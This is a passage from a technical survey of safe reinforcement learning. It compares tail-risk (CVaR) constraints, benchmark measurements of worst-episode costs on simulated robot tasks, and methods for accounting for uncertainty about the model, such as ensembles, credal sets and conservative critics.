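The same experiments give the clearest evidence against the Gaussian assumption. A Gaussian fitted to the means and variances at the end of training predicts that about one episode in a billion goes over budget on EcoAnt. The actual rate was two million times higher than predicted on EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher than predicted on PointGoal.

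Canary's reliability reduced its reward, which was about a third lower than CVaR-CPO's on EcoAnt and PointGoal. On these two tasks, the Cantelli inequality itself caused the loss. The typical policy ended with its mean cost 6.1 standard deviations below the budget on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the seven that the constraint requires. Every run on these tasks violated the Cantelli constraint, yet on average well under 2% of episodes went over budget.

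## How do trained agents behave in their worst episodes?

Most evaluations of safe reinforcement learning report a policy's mean cost but not how cost varies between episodes, even when the algorithm trains on the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) raises the multiplier when the CVaR of recent episode costs exceeds the budget, but its main results give the mean over 30 test episodes. On PointGoal1, where a simple robot drives to goals among fixed hazards, that mean was 16.9 with a budget of 25. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes could have averaged between 16.9 and 169.

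In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming published measurements of this tail in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. "Worst" again means the highest-cost episodes under a single model, here the training simulator. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, with a cost budget of 25. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes without random variation in its actions, and every navigation episode had a new layout. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its ten highest-cost episodes, which estimates CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, is at most 25.

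### Standard algorithms on navigation tasks

They first tested five algorithms that limit only the mean. Three add a multiplier to a common learning algorithm (SAC, TRPO or PPO). The other two are Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and FOCOPS, which simplifies CPO's update. The table shows averages over one to four training runs.

| Algorithm | Task | Reward | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth ÷ budget |
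|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a multiplier | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO with a multiplier | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| SAC with a multiplier | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
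| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

Eight of the nine rows also exceed the limit on the mean, so they are failures of ordinary constrained training, and we can learn little from them about the risks a mean limit misses. Only CPO on PointGoal1 was safe on average but unsafe in the tail. Its mean of 19 is a total of 1,900 per hundred episodes. The worst ten episodes account for 1,390 of that, and the other ninety average less than 6.

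PointPush1, in which the robot must push a box to a goal, provides two more cases. SAC with a multiplier had an average cost of 8 over all episodes and 76 over the worst tenth. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, averaged 20 over all episodes and 204 over the worst tenth. For both policies, the worst-tenth average was about ten times the overall average, which is the highest ratio possible, so nearly all the cost came from one episode in ten.

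CPO earned about a tenth of the reward of the better policies on PointGoal1, and the two PointPush1 policies earned none, so none of these three cases involves a capable agent that occasionally has an accident. Tetteh and Fleming also plotted how cost built up within episodes for one OQ-SAC policy per task. In the worst navigation episodes, violations continued through much of the episode, as they would if the robot had stopped inside a hazard.

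### Stricter constraints on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They made 38 training runs, each with a different configuration.

Feasibility gating (13 runs) predicts whether a violation is coming. A critic $V_h$ learns from the rule

$$V_h(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \max\bigl\{h_t,\; \gamma\, V_h(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr\} ,$$

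where $h_t$ is 1 if the agent violates a constraint at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A violation $k$ steps ahead therefore gives a value of about $\gamma^k$. In one version, the agent maximises reward in states that the critic considers safe and minimises $V_h$ elsewhere. The critic ignores duration, so a robot approaching a hazard gets the same value whether it will spend one step there or 500.

Budget as state (4 runs) follows an earlier method, Sauté RL. The agent observes the unspent fraction of its budget, $z_t$, which starts at $z_0 = 1$ and updates as $z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t/d$. Once $z_t$ is negative, a penalty replaces the task reward. If the penalty is the same at every step, an agent that is already over budget gains nothing by avoiding further hazards.

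The tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) keeps an ordinary cost critic but updates the multiplier from the last ten training episodes, using either their CVaR at 0.1 or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The CVaR version is very noisy because the worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode. With the 90/10 policy from the earlier sections, all ten episodes would have zero cost 35% of the time, and the multiplier would then fall even though the true CVaR is 100.

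The last family (9 runs) uses a quantile critic similar to WCSAC's and penalises each action by the average of its highest predicted costs. The multiplier depends on the costs of completed episodes. A quarter of each training batch comes from the 10% of stored steps with the highest costs.

All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, reward fell towards zero, while cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming ran the full 100-episode test on seventeen PointGoal1 policies, one of them unconstrained, and none was tail-safe. They tried only the last two families on PointButton1. In the training logs for those runs, reward was almost zero and tail costs ranged from 200 to 420.

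These policies failed at the task and still incurred cost. The hazards on PointGoal1 do not move, so a robot could have avoided all cost by standing still outside them. Tetteh and Fleming leave the cause of the failure open, but suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go to earn reward, which would make it hard for any penalty to discourage entering hazards without also discouraging the task.

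### Optimistic exploration: ORAC and OQ-SAC

A cautious agent may also stop exploring before it finds behaviour that is both safe and useful. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small maze with a cost budget of 5. The short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one. A guard is present in 15% of episodes, so the path's mean cost is 4.7, which is within budget, but the worst 5% of episodes cost 20. The long path always costs 4.

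SAC with a multiplier took the short path in every run. WCSAC, which limited the worst 5% of outcomes, found the long path in 60% of its ten runs, but in only 30% when the guard appeared in just 10% of episodes. In the other runs, WCSAC learned to take neither path.

McCarthy and colleagues' algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), found the long path in 100% and 80% of runs. It extends WCSAC with an ensemble of cost critics, which learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Where the critics disagree, the agent has little experience, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. ORAC uses it to encourage exploration. While collecting data, the agent moves its actions in the direction that increases

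$$\underbrace{(\bar q + \beta_R\, s_q)}_{\text{optimistic reward}} - \lambda\, \underbrace{(\bar c - \beta_C\, s_c)}_{\text{optimistic tail cost}} ,$$

where $\bar q$ and $\bar c$ are the critics' average estimates of future reward and of the CVaR of future cost, $s_q$ and $s_c$ are the standard deviations between critics, and $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ set the degree of optimism. ORAC computes the cost bound quantile by quantile and lowers the weight $\lambda$ when the optimistic cost is under budget. The policy that it finally deploys learns from WCSAC's usual objective, without the optimism. ORAC does not promise safety during training.

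OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC) adapts ORAC. It has three reward critics and three cost critics, penalises the predicted worst quarter of future costs, and trains more often on costly steps. Its multiplier is fixed, and chosen by hand for each task (between 0.06 and 0.15 for navigation, and between 20 and 30 for locomotion), so the budget never enters the training objective. This makes OQ-SAC a penalty method of the kind that Ray and colleagues argued against.

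### Locomotion tasks

The locomotion tasks reward a simulated animal or walking robot for moving forward and penalize it for each step above the speed limit. Several methods kept these penalties under control in the worst episodes. The table shows averages over three training runs, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d.

| Task | OQ-SAC: reward | worst tenth | SAC with a multiplier: reward | worst tenth | PPO with a multiplier: reward | worst tenth |
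|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run except one on Walker2d, where the worst tenth of episodes averaged 28.3. SAC with a multiplier, which limits only the mean, was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d. PPO with a multiplier had at least one unsafe run on each task. Tetteh and Fleming also tested WCSAC with a Gaussian critic and a fixed multiplier. It was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its reward on Ant was negative.

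OQ-SAC worked without its CVaR penalty. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on the mean, every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper was still tail-safe, and the average reward on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246. Every run was also tail-safe when they kept the CVaR penalty and removed the optimistic exploration, with a reward of 1,162 on Hopper.

A simple bound explains how a limit on the mean can be enough. Since costs are never negative,

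$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha} ,$$

so any policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less is tail-safe under this protocol. OQ-SAC's mean costs on the four locomotion tasks were between 0 and 2.4. An ordinary expected-cost constraint with its budget reduced to $\alpha d$ therefore implies the CVaR constraint with budget $d$, and the only question is how much reward the stricter budget costs.

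Tetteh and Fleming tried reduced budgets of 10 and 5, with one training run each. Both budgets are too large for the bound to guarantee anything. SAC with a multiplier produced tail-safe policies on both HalfCheetah (reward 1,693) and Hopper (1,000). PPO with a multiplier did so only on Hopper (1,319).

### Safe episodes with high reward

Tetteh and Fleming propose that a tail is controllable when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in reward. They examined 200 episodes from each of several OQ-SAC policies. All the HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of the Walker2d episodes were within budget, with median rewards above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those had high rewards.

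This describes successful policies well but explains little, because part of it follows from the definition of tail safety. If the ten most costly of 100 episodes average at most 25, at least one of the ten is within budget, and so are the other 90. A tail-safe policy must therefore have at least 91 safe episodes in 100. It is harder to explain why training finds such policies on some tasks and not on others. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that they cannot determine this from their data, since every success was on a locomotion task and every failure on a navigation task.

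One experiment varied the difficulty within a single task, PointGoal1, by changing the number of hazards. Each setting had one training run, and all runs used the same multiplier.

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within budget | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail grows with the number of hazards, except in the run with two hazards, where the agent did not learn the task. That run shows that a policy can be safe in 94% of episodes and still be unsafe in the tail. Its worst ten episodes averaged 116, so the six unsafe ones must have averaged between 177 and 194.

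With only one run per setting, the two-hazard result could be bad luck. The multiplier was also fixed, so the test shows how the tail grows under a constant penalty, but not whether a stronger penalty would have brought it within budget. With one hazard, that looks quite possible.

The main results also rest on little data. Most come from three training runs, and each run's tail estimate is an average of ten episodes, so one very bad episode can determine whether a policy counts as safe.

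The division between locomotion and navigation does not hold elsewhere. On EcoAnt, the battery-limited running task that Tangri and Calliess used, Canary earned 94% less reward than the unconstrained agent. Under a speed limit, an agent can still earn a good reward by running just below the limit, but on EcoAnt every fast step uses energy. How closely cost is tied to reward probably matters more than whether the robot walks or navigates.

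### Other measurements on navigation tasks

In two other studies, agents on navigation tasks stayed close to or within budget in their worst episodes while keeping most of the reward. McCarthy and colleagues trained ten runs per method on modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 400 steps per episode and a budget of 10, and tested each policy for 100 episodes. "Half" and "quarter" in the first column show which part of the distribution the algorithm limited.

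| Method | PointGoal1: reward | worst half | worst quarter | PointButton1: reward | worst half | worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a multiplier | 35.1 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC, half | 33.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| ORAC, half | 34.2 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| WCSAC, quarter | 32.1 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, quarter | 32.8 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

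On PointGoal1, ORAC brought the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes down to the budget and kept 93% of the reward of SAC with a multiplier. The worst tenth can average at most 2.5 times as much as the worst quarter, so its average cost was at most 2.5 times the budget, compared with at least 4.4 times in Tetteh and Fleming's table. Both budgets allow violations in 2.5% of steps, but McCarthy and colleagues made each simulation step longer, so a robot probably crosses a hazard in fewer steps and incurs a lower cost.

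Optimism contributed little on these two tasks, where WCSAC did almost as well as ORAC. How CVaR was computed mattered more. For this comparison, McCarthy and colleagues gave WCSAC the threshold formula from Kim and colleagues' SRCPO. In a separate test with five runs on PointGoal1, the worst half was at 9.0 with the threshold formula and 14.3 with the older version, which averages the highest predicted quantiles. Tetteh and Fleming's quantile critic also averages the highest quantiles, which may partly explain why it failed.

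The clearest counterexample to uncontrollable navigation tails is an algorithm by Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their agent also observes its accumulated cost, but the constraint applies to the expected excess over a budget $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C - b)^+\bigr] \le 0 ,$$

with a small tolerance in practice. Cost below the budget is free, and every unit above it adds to the penalty, so an agent that is already over budget still has a reason to avoid hazards. In one version, training draws the budget at random between 0 and 30, and the user can then choose a budget without retraining. The table shows results on CarGoal1, where a car-like robot drives to goals among hazards, with a budget of 25 and 1,000 test episodes for each of five runs.

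| Constraint | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, no memory of past cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Mean cost, with memory | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess, random budgets in training | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess, one budget in training | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The agents in the first two rows earn high reward and are safe on average but unsafe in the tail. None of the standard algorithms in Tetteh and Fleming's tests produced this combination. The two rows also show that memory of past cost does not help if the constraint still applies to the mean.

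Moghimi and Ávila Pires do not report CVaR, but Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives an upper bound on it. If the formula's threshold is set to the budget of 25, the average over the worst tenth of episodes is at most 25 plus ten times the expected excess over the budget. This bound is 31.0 for the agent trained on random budgets and 25.6 for the agent trained on a single budget. The second agent therefore kept its tail average within the budget or exceeded it by at most 0.6, and it kept 82% of the reward of the agent in the first row.

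The agents in Tetteh and Fleming's study may have failed on PointGoal1 more because of their training than because of the task. They trained for a million steps, whereas McCarthy and colleagues used five million, and Lee and colleagues used five to ten million for the navigation policies that had zero cost in their last ten test episodes. Ten zero-cost episodes are weak evidence about a tail, as the wet-ramp example showed, but the standard algorithms also did better in another study. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), PPO with a multiplier earned 23.5 on a Goal task at a mean cost of 20.7, compared with 10.2 at a mean cost of 55 for Tetteh and Fleming's version.

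In Tangri and Calliess's PointGoal experiments, by contrast, Canary and CVaR-CPO lost more than 90% of the unconstrained reward, but the 2% limit was also stricter.

Button and Push tasks look harder under any constraint. In the preference-based study, PPO with a multiplier earned a reward of only 2.6 on Button and 1.8 on Push under a mean cost limit of 20. On PointButton1, ORAC brought the worst half of episodes, but not the worst quarter, within budget with almost no loss of reward. The worst tenth is at least as costly as the worst quarter, so none of McCarthy and colleagues' average results on that task would meet Tetteh and Fleming's standard for the worst tenth.

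## How can a constraint count what the agent does not know?

As the wet-ramp example showed, a tail constraint offers no protection if its model is wrong. To guard against that, the agent must estimate how wrong its cost estimate could be. In this section, "worst case" therefore means an unfavourable model or cost estimate among several plausible ones. Under each model, the cost is usually still an average over episodes.

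### Posteriors, Gaussian processes and ensembles

A Bayesian posterior is a probability distribution over the possible answers, given some starting belief (the prior) and the data. For transitions between a finite number of states, the usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. For each state and action, the agent gives every possible next state $j$ a count $n_j$, which starts at a prior value such as 1 and grows by 1 each time that transition occurs. With $n = \sum_j n_j$, the posterior mean and variance of the transition probability $p_j$ are

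$$\mathbb{E}[p_j] = \frac{n_j}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[p_j] = \frac{n_j\,(n - n_j)}{n^2 (n+1)} .$$

Suppose the counts of slips and clean crossings both start at 1 for the wet ramp, where a slip has a cost of 200. After 20 clean crossings, the counts are 1 and 21. The mean slip rate is then 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, and the posterior probability that the rate is above 13.3% is 5%. After 200 clean crossings, the mean is about 0.5% and the standard deviation is about 0.5 percentage points.

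Counting doesn't work for continuous quantities such as speed. A Gaussian process instead assumes that similar inputs have similar costs. Before any data, it gives every input a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$. An exact measurement $y_0$ at input $x_0$ changes these to

$$\mu(x) = m + k\,(y_0 - m), \qquad \sigma(x) = s\sqrt{1 - k^2} ,$$

where $k$ is the assumed correlation between the costs at $x$ and $x_0$. It is 1 at $x_0$ and falls towards 0 with distance. With many noisy measurements the formulas need matrices, but they work in the same way. The confidence band is $\mu(x) \pm \beta\sigma(x)$, and $\beta$ sets its width.

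Suppose that $m = 20$, $s = 10$ and $\beta = 2$, and that a robot has measured a cost of 8 at one speed. The top of the band is 8 at that speed, 28.8 at a speed where the correlation has fallen to 0.6, and 40 at very different speeds. With a budget of 25, the robot may use only speeds close to the one it has tried. The formula for $\sigma$ does not contain $y_0$, so the width of the band depends on where the robot has measured, not on the cost it measured there. If the designer assumes too strong a correlation, the band is too narrow, and surprising measurements will not widen it unless the robot revises the assumed correlation.

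Exact posteriors are impractical for large neural networks, so most deep reinforcement learning methods estimate uncertainty with an ensemble of networks that start from different random weights, such as ORAC's cost critics. Often each network is also trained on a different sample of the data. The networks end up with similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their initial differences tend to persist elsewhere. The standard deviation of their predictions serves as $\sigma$.

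Ensembles have no explicit prior, which matters most before the first accident. If five networks learn from different samples of the 20 accident-free ramp crossings, every sample contains only zero costs. All five networks will predict a cost near zero on the ramp, and their predictions will barely differ.

### The plausible set and calibration

The plausible set contains the models consistent with the data at a stated confidence. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, define it by relative likelihood, including a model if it makes the data at least $\kappa$ times as probable as the best-fitting model does. They call such a set of probability distributions a credal set.

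Suppose a car has passed a spot $k$ times without a crash. The best-fitting crash probability is zero, which makes this record certain, while a crash probability of $p$ gives the record a probability of $(1-p)^k$. The plausible values are therefore

$$0 \le p \le 1 - \kappa^{1/k} .$$

With $\kappa = 0.15$, the upper end is 85% after one pass, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty.

A 95% set is calibrated if it contains the true model in 95% of cases when one repeats the data collection many times. For a confidence band around a learned function $f$, the usual definition covers all states and actions at once:

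$$\Pr\bigl( |f(s,a) - \mu(s,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma(s,a) \text{ for all } s,a \bigr) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

Calibration makes the plausible set useful for safety. If a policy stays within budget under every model in a calibrated 95% set, it stays within budget in the real environment with 95% confidence.

Standard approximations can fail when accidents are rare. With plenty of data, $\kappa = 0.15$ gives a set with about 95% confidence for a single unknown probability. But if the ramp's true slip rate is just above 9%, 15% of datasets of 20 crossings contain no slips. For those datasets the set ends at 9% and excludes the true rate, so it contains the true rate at most 85% of the time. The 9% upper end gives a mean cost of 18, within the budget of 25, whereas the exact 95% bound from the first section gave 27.8.

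An agent can check calibration by comparing its predictions with data it has set aside, but only where it has data. Calibration alone is also not enough, because a band that covers every possible cost always contains the true cost but gives the agent no information.

### Margin, CVaR or maximum

An agent with several plausible cost estimates has to turn them into one number to compare with the budget. Suppose five models predict mean episode costs of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 48 for the same policy, and the budget is 25.

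| Rule | Calculation | Result | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $90/5$ | 18 | Yes |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | $18 + 15$ | 33 | No |
| CVaR across models, $\alpha = 0.6$ | $(48+12+11)/3$ | 23.7 | Yes |
| CVaR across models, $\alpha = 0.4$ | $(48+12)/2$ | 30 | No |
| Maximum | $48$ | 48 | No |

Taking the plain mean over models handles the agent's uncertainty about the model like any other randomness. This gives the ordinary expected-cost constraint with an extra average over models, so four models with low expected cost can offset one with high expected cost, just as low-cost episodes can offset a high-cost one.

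The other rules differ in how much weight they give the fifth model. The margin rejects the policy for any $\beta$ above 0.47. CVaR, applied here to the worst fraction of models instead of episodes, rejects it for any $\alpha$ below 0.54. The maximum always rejects it, and adding models can only make the maximum stricter. If the fifth model came from a failed training run, the maximum rejects a good policy because of that one model.

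The margin can be stricter than the maximum. With five models, no prediction can lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so the margin with $\beta = 2$ is always at least as strict as the maximum. The margin also grows when one prediction is unusually low. If the predictions are 0, 24, 24, 24 and 24, all of them are within budget, but the mean plus one standard deviation is 28.8. CVaR and the maximum cannot exceed the highest prediction.

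*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) applies CVaR across an ensemble of critics for a simulated four-legged robot. Each critic predicts the probability that the robot will avoid failure over the next few steps, and CVaR averages the lowest predictions. A filter then changes the policy's actions only as much as needed to keep this average from falling too quickly.

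### A shortcut with no recorded crash

In October 2026, Löhr and colleagues tested what the plausible set adds to a tail criterion. A car must reach a goal on a small grid. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives ($1 - 0.9^3$) end in a crash. The detour takes 26 steps and is safe. Each step reduces the reward by 1, a crash reduces it by 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the goal adds 40. The short route has the higher expected reward, 20.4 against 14.

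The agent plans from a fixed dataset with 1,000 crash-free visits to every ordinary cell but only $k$ visits to every hazard cell, where $k$ ranges from 1 to 50. Löhr and colleagues compared three ways to plan:

- maximise expected reward under the best-fitting crash probabilities,
- minimise the CVaR of the loss over the worst 10% of drives, under the same probabilities, and
- minimise that CVaR while treating every crash probability in the plausible set as possible.

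With $L$ for the loss (the negative of the total reward), the third agent solves

$$\min_\pi \min_z \Bigl\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha} \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\bigl[(L - z)^+\bigr] \Bigr\} ,$$

which is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with a maximum over models inside. "Worst case" thus has two meanings here, the worst outcomes and the worst plausible model.

For each of 150 random datasets, each agent planned a route and drove it 1,000 times. The first agent crashed in 27% of drives on average. The second took the short route whenever its data contained no crash, because its model then had no tail risk to avoid. The third never crashed at any value of $k$.

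On a larger map, the shortcut crossed twelve hazard cells, and driving it ended in a crash 13.5% of the time. The second agent took the shortcut in every dataset with up to 67 visits per hazard cell, and in 73% of datasets with 90 visits. It was safe only with 167 or more visits. The third agent took the detour from the first visit.

The comparison shows that a tail criterion without epistemic uncertainty fails when data are scarce, but it does not show how much reward the third agent can lose by being too cautious. Suppose the three hazard cells on the small map had been harmless and the data contained 50 clean passes through each. The highest plausible crash probability would be 3.7% per cell, or 10.8% for the whole route. Because 10.8% is more than a tenth, the worst tenth of drives under the worst plausible model would all be crashes. The agent would still take the detour and lose 18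 points per drive.

The detour is attractive only because the agent has visited the ordinary cells so many times. Even after 1,000 visits without a crash, a cell's plausible crash probability reaches 0.19%, which adds up to 4.6% over the detour's 25 intermediate cells. On a long route through cells the agent has rarely visited, small uncertainties at each step can add up to more than a well-measured danger.

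### Confidence in a risk estimate

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, use the Dirichlet posterior to limit risk while the agent is still learning. The agent can see which states within a few steps are unsafe. For each action, it estimates the risk $\rho$ of entering an unsafe state within the next $m$ steps if it afterwards always chooses what looks like the safest action. The posterior mean transition probabilities give an estimate $\bar\rho$. A linear approximation gives its variance,

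$$V \approx \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial p_i} \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial p_j}\, \mathrm{Cov}(p_i, p_j) ,$$

so a transition matters most if the agent knows little about it and the risk depends on it strongly. Cantelli's inequality, which Canary applied to the randomness of episodes, here applies to the agent's beliefs:

$$\Pr\Bigl( \rho \le \bar\rho + \sqrt{\tfrac{1-\delta}{\delta}\, V} \Bigr) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

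This is a margin of $\beta$ standard deviations, where $\beta$ depends on the required confidence and is 3 for 90% and 4.4 for 95%. Like Canary's bound, it is loose. After 20 clean crossings of the ramp, it gives 90% confidence that the slip rate is below about 18%, while the limit computed directly from the posterior is about 10%.

The agent may take only actions whose risk bound is below a set maximum. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest $\bar\rho$. The confidence it requires in a state falls towards zero as it revisits that state, so eventually only $\bar\rho$ matters.

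In the main test, an agent had to cross a narrow bridge on a 20-by-20 grid, where 4% of moves went in a random direction. The table gives averages over ten experiments in which the agent had five possible actions. The agent ran out of time in episodes that were neither a success nor a failure.

| Prior belief about moves | Maximum risk | Episodes | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
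| All outcomes equally likely | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Intended move 75% likely | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Intended move 96% likely (correct) | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Intended move 96% likely (correct) | 0.3% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| None (Q-learning with a penalty) | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

With the uninformative prior, a stricter limit led to more failures per episode. The first time the agent came near an unsafe state, every action seemed to carry more than a 1% risk, so it chose one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action looked safest, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. In one state it settled on standing still and left only when it slipped.

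The prior that underestimated the agent's control led to fewer failures than the correct prior at the same limit. But with nine actions instead of five, the agent had only 17.6 successes in 500 episodes under this prior, against 391.7 under the correct one. In a Pacman game with about 4,000 states, the method reached a 75% success rate after 311 episodes and 77 failures, while Q-learning with a penalty failed in all 1,500 episodes.

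Mitta and colleagues' approach needs a finite list of states and counts for every transition. The other algorithms in this section use neural networks, and most estimate uncertainty from how much their cost critics disagree.

### Disagreement as a penalty

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, keep the usual limit on mean cost but penalise actions about which five cost critics disagree. Each critic starts from its own random weights and ignores a random fifth of the samples in every update. BCPPO then updates the policy with

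$$A = \mathrm{norm}(A_r) - \lambda\, \mathrm{norm}\bigl(A_c + b\,\sigma_c\bigr) ,$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ measure how much more reward and cost an action brings than the policy's average action in that state, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation between critics, and "norm" rescales each part to mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch.

The coefficient $b$ comes from Bachelier's 1900 formula for option prices, which gives the expected amount by which a Gaussian variable exceeds a threshold. Hou and colleagues set the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the critics' mean, so the formula reduces to a constant times $\sigma_c$. With their default settings, $b$ is about 0.002, so a margin of one standard deviation would be about 460 times as large.

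The penalty also has no effect when the multiplier $\lambda$ is zero. On the Ant task, $\lambda$ was positive in only 0.1% of the logged updates, so disagreement can hardly explain BCPPO's results there.

Hou and colleagues trained seven algorithms on five tasks, five times each, and tested each of the 175 resulting policies for 20 episodes. They replaced the tasks' own costs with a small cost for large actions and a spike whenever the agent's observation vector became unusually large. "Tail" in the table is the highest cost per step in any of the 20 episodes, averaged over runs. CPPO is a version of PPO that gives extra weight to the highest-cost sampled episodes.

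| Method | Goal1: reward | tail | Push1: reward | tail | Hopper: reward | tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 17.4 | 0.173 | 0.72 | 0.198 | 773 | 0.013 |
| CPPO | 17.1 | 0.053 | 0.19 | 0.284 | 607 | 0.009 |
| CPO | 25.1 | 1.695 | 0.31 | 1.464 | 2,341 | 0.015 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 18.8 | 2.013 | 0.41 | 1.332 | 3,498 | 0.099 |

No algorithm had both a higher average reward and a lower average tail cost than BCPPO on any task. This is a modest claim, because it also holds for any algorithm that has the highest reward or the lowest tail cost. On Hopper, CPO earned three times BCPPO's reward with almost the same tail cost. BCPPO beat its competitors on both measures in 13 of 30 comparisons, but the confidence intervals supported both advantages in only three of these.

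Removing the penalty had mixed effects. The full method had higher reward on Button1, lower tail cost on Push1, and better averages on both measures on Hopper, with large variation between runs. In a test of single updates, the penalty made actions with more disagreement less likely, but the effect was weak (rank correlation −0.12).

### Raised cost estimates and flat gradients

Some algorithms respond to uncertainty by raising the critic's cost estimates. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), the critic estimates the probability of failure. Training raises its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. The policy then avoids actions not yet shown to be safe.

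A policy learns from differences between actions, however. It follows the gradient

$$\nabla_a Q_R(s,a) - \lambda\, \nabla_a Q_C(s,a) ,$$

where $Q_R$ and $Q_C$ are the reward and cost critics' estimates. Adding the same amount to every cost would leave $\nabla_a Q_C$ unchanged but could push the estimated average over budget, so that $\lambda$ keeps rising. In practice the increase is also uneven. Suppose that two actions have true costs of 2 and 20, and that conservative training raises the estimates to 24 and 26. The difference has shrunk from 18 to 2, so the critic gives the policy only a ninth of the original reason to prefer the safer action.

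Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, try to raise estimates only where the critic is uncertain. Their Uncertain Safety Critic uses a single network. Let $g$ be the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the network's weights, and $g_i$ the same gradient for sample $i$ of the current training batch. The uncertainty score is

$$u(s,a) = g^\top \Bigl( \sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \varepsilon I \Bigr)^{-1} g ,$$

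where $\varepsilon I$ is a small term that keeps the matrix invertible. The score is high if the prediction depends on combinations of weights that the batch hardly pins down. Bayesian linear regression has a posterior variance of the same form. The weight on the conservative part of the training loss is then

$$\tilde u = \log(1 + u) \times \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the predicted cost is above the batch average,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

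This weight is small in well-sampled, low-cost regions, so the cost differences there should remain intact. After each update, the method picks the most uncertain samples and creates artificial cost targets for them by interpolating from similar samples with confident predictions. If a narrow hazard lies between safe samples, interpolation would wrongly assign it a low cost.

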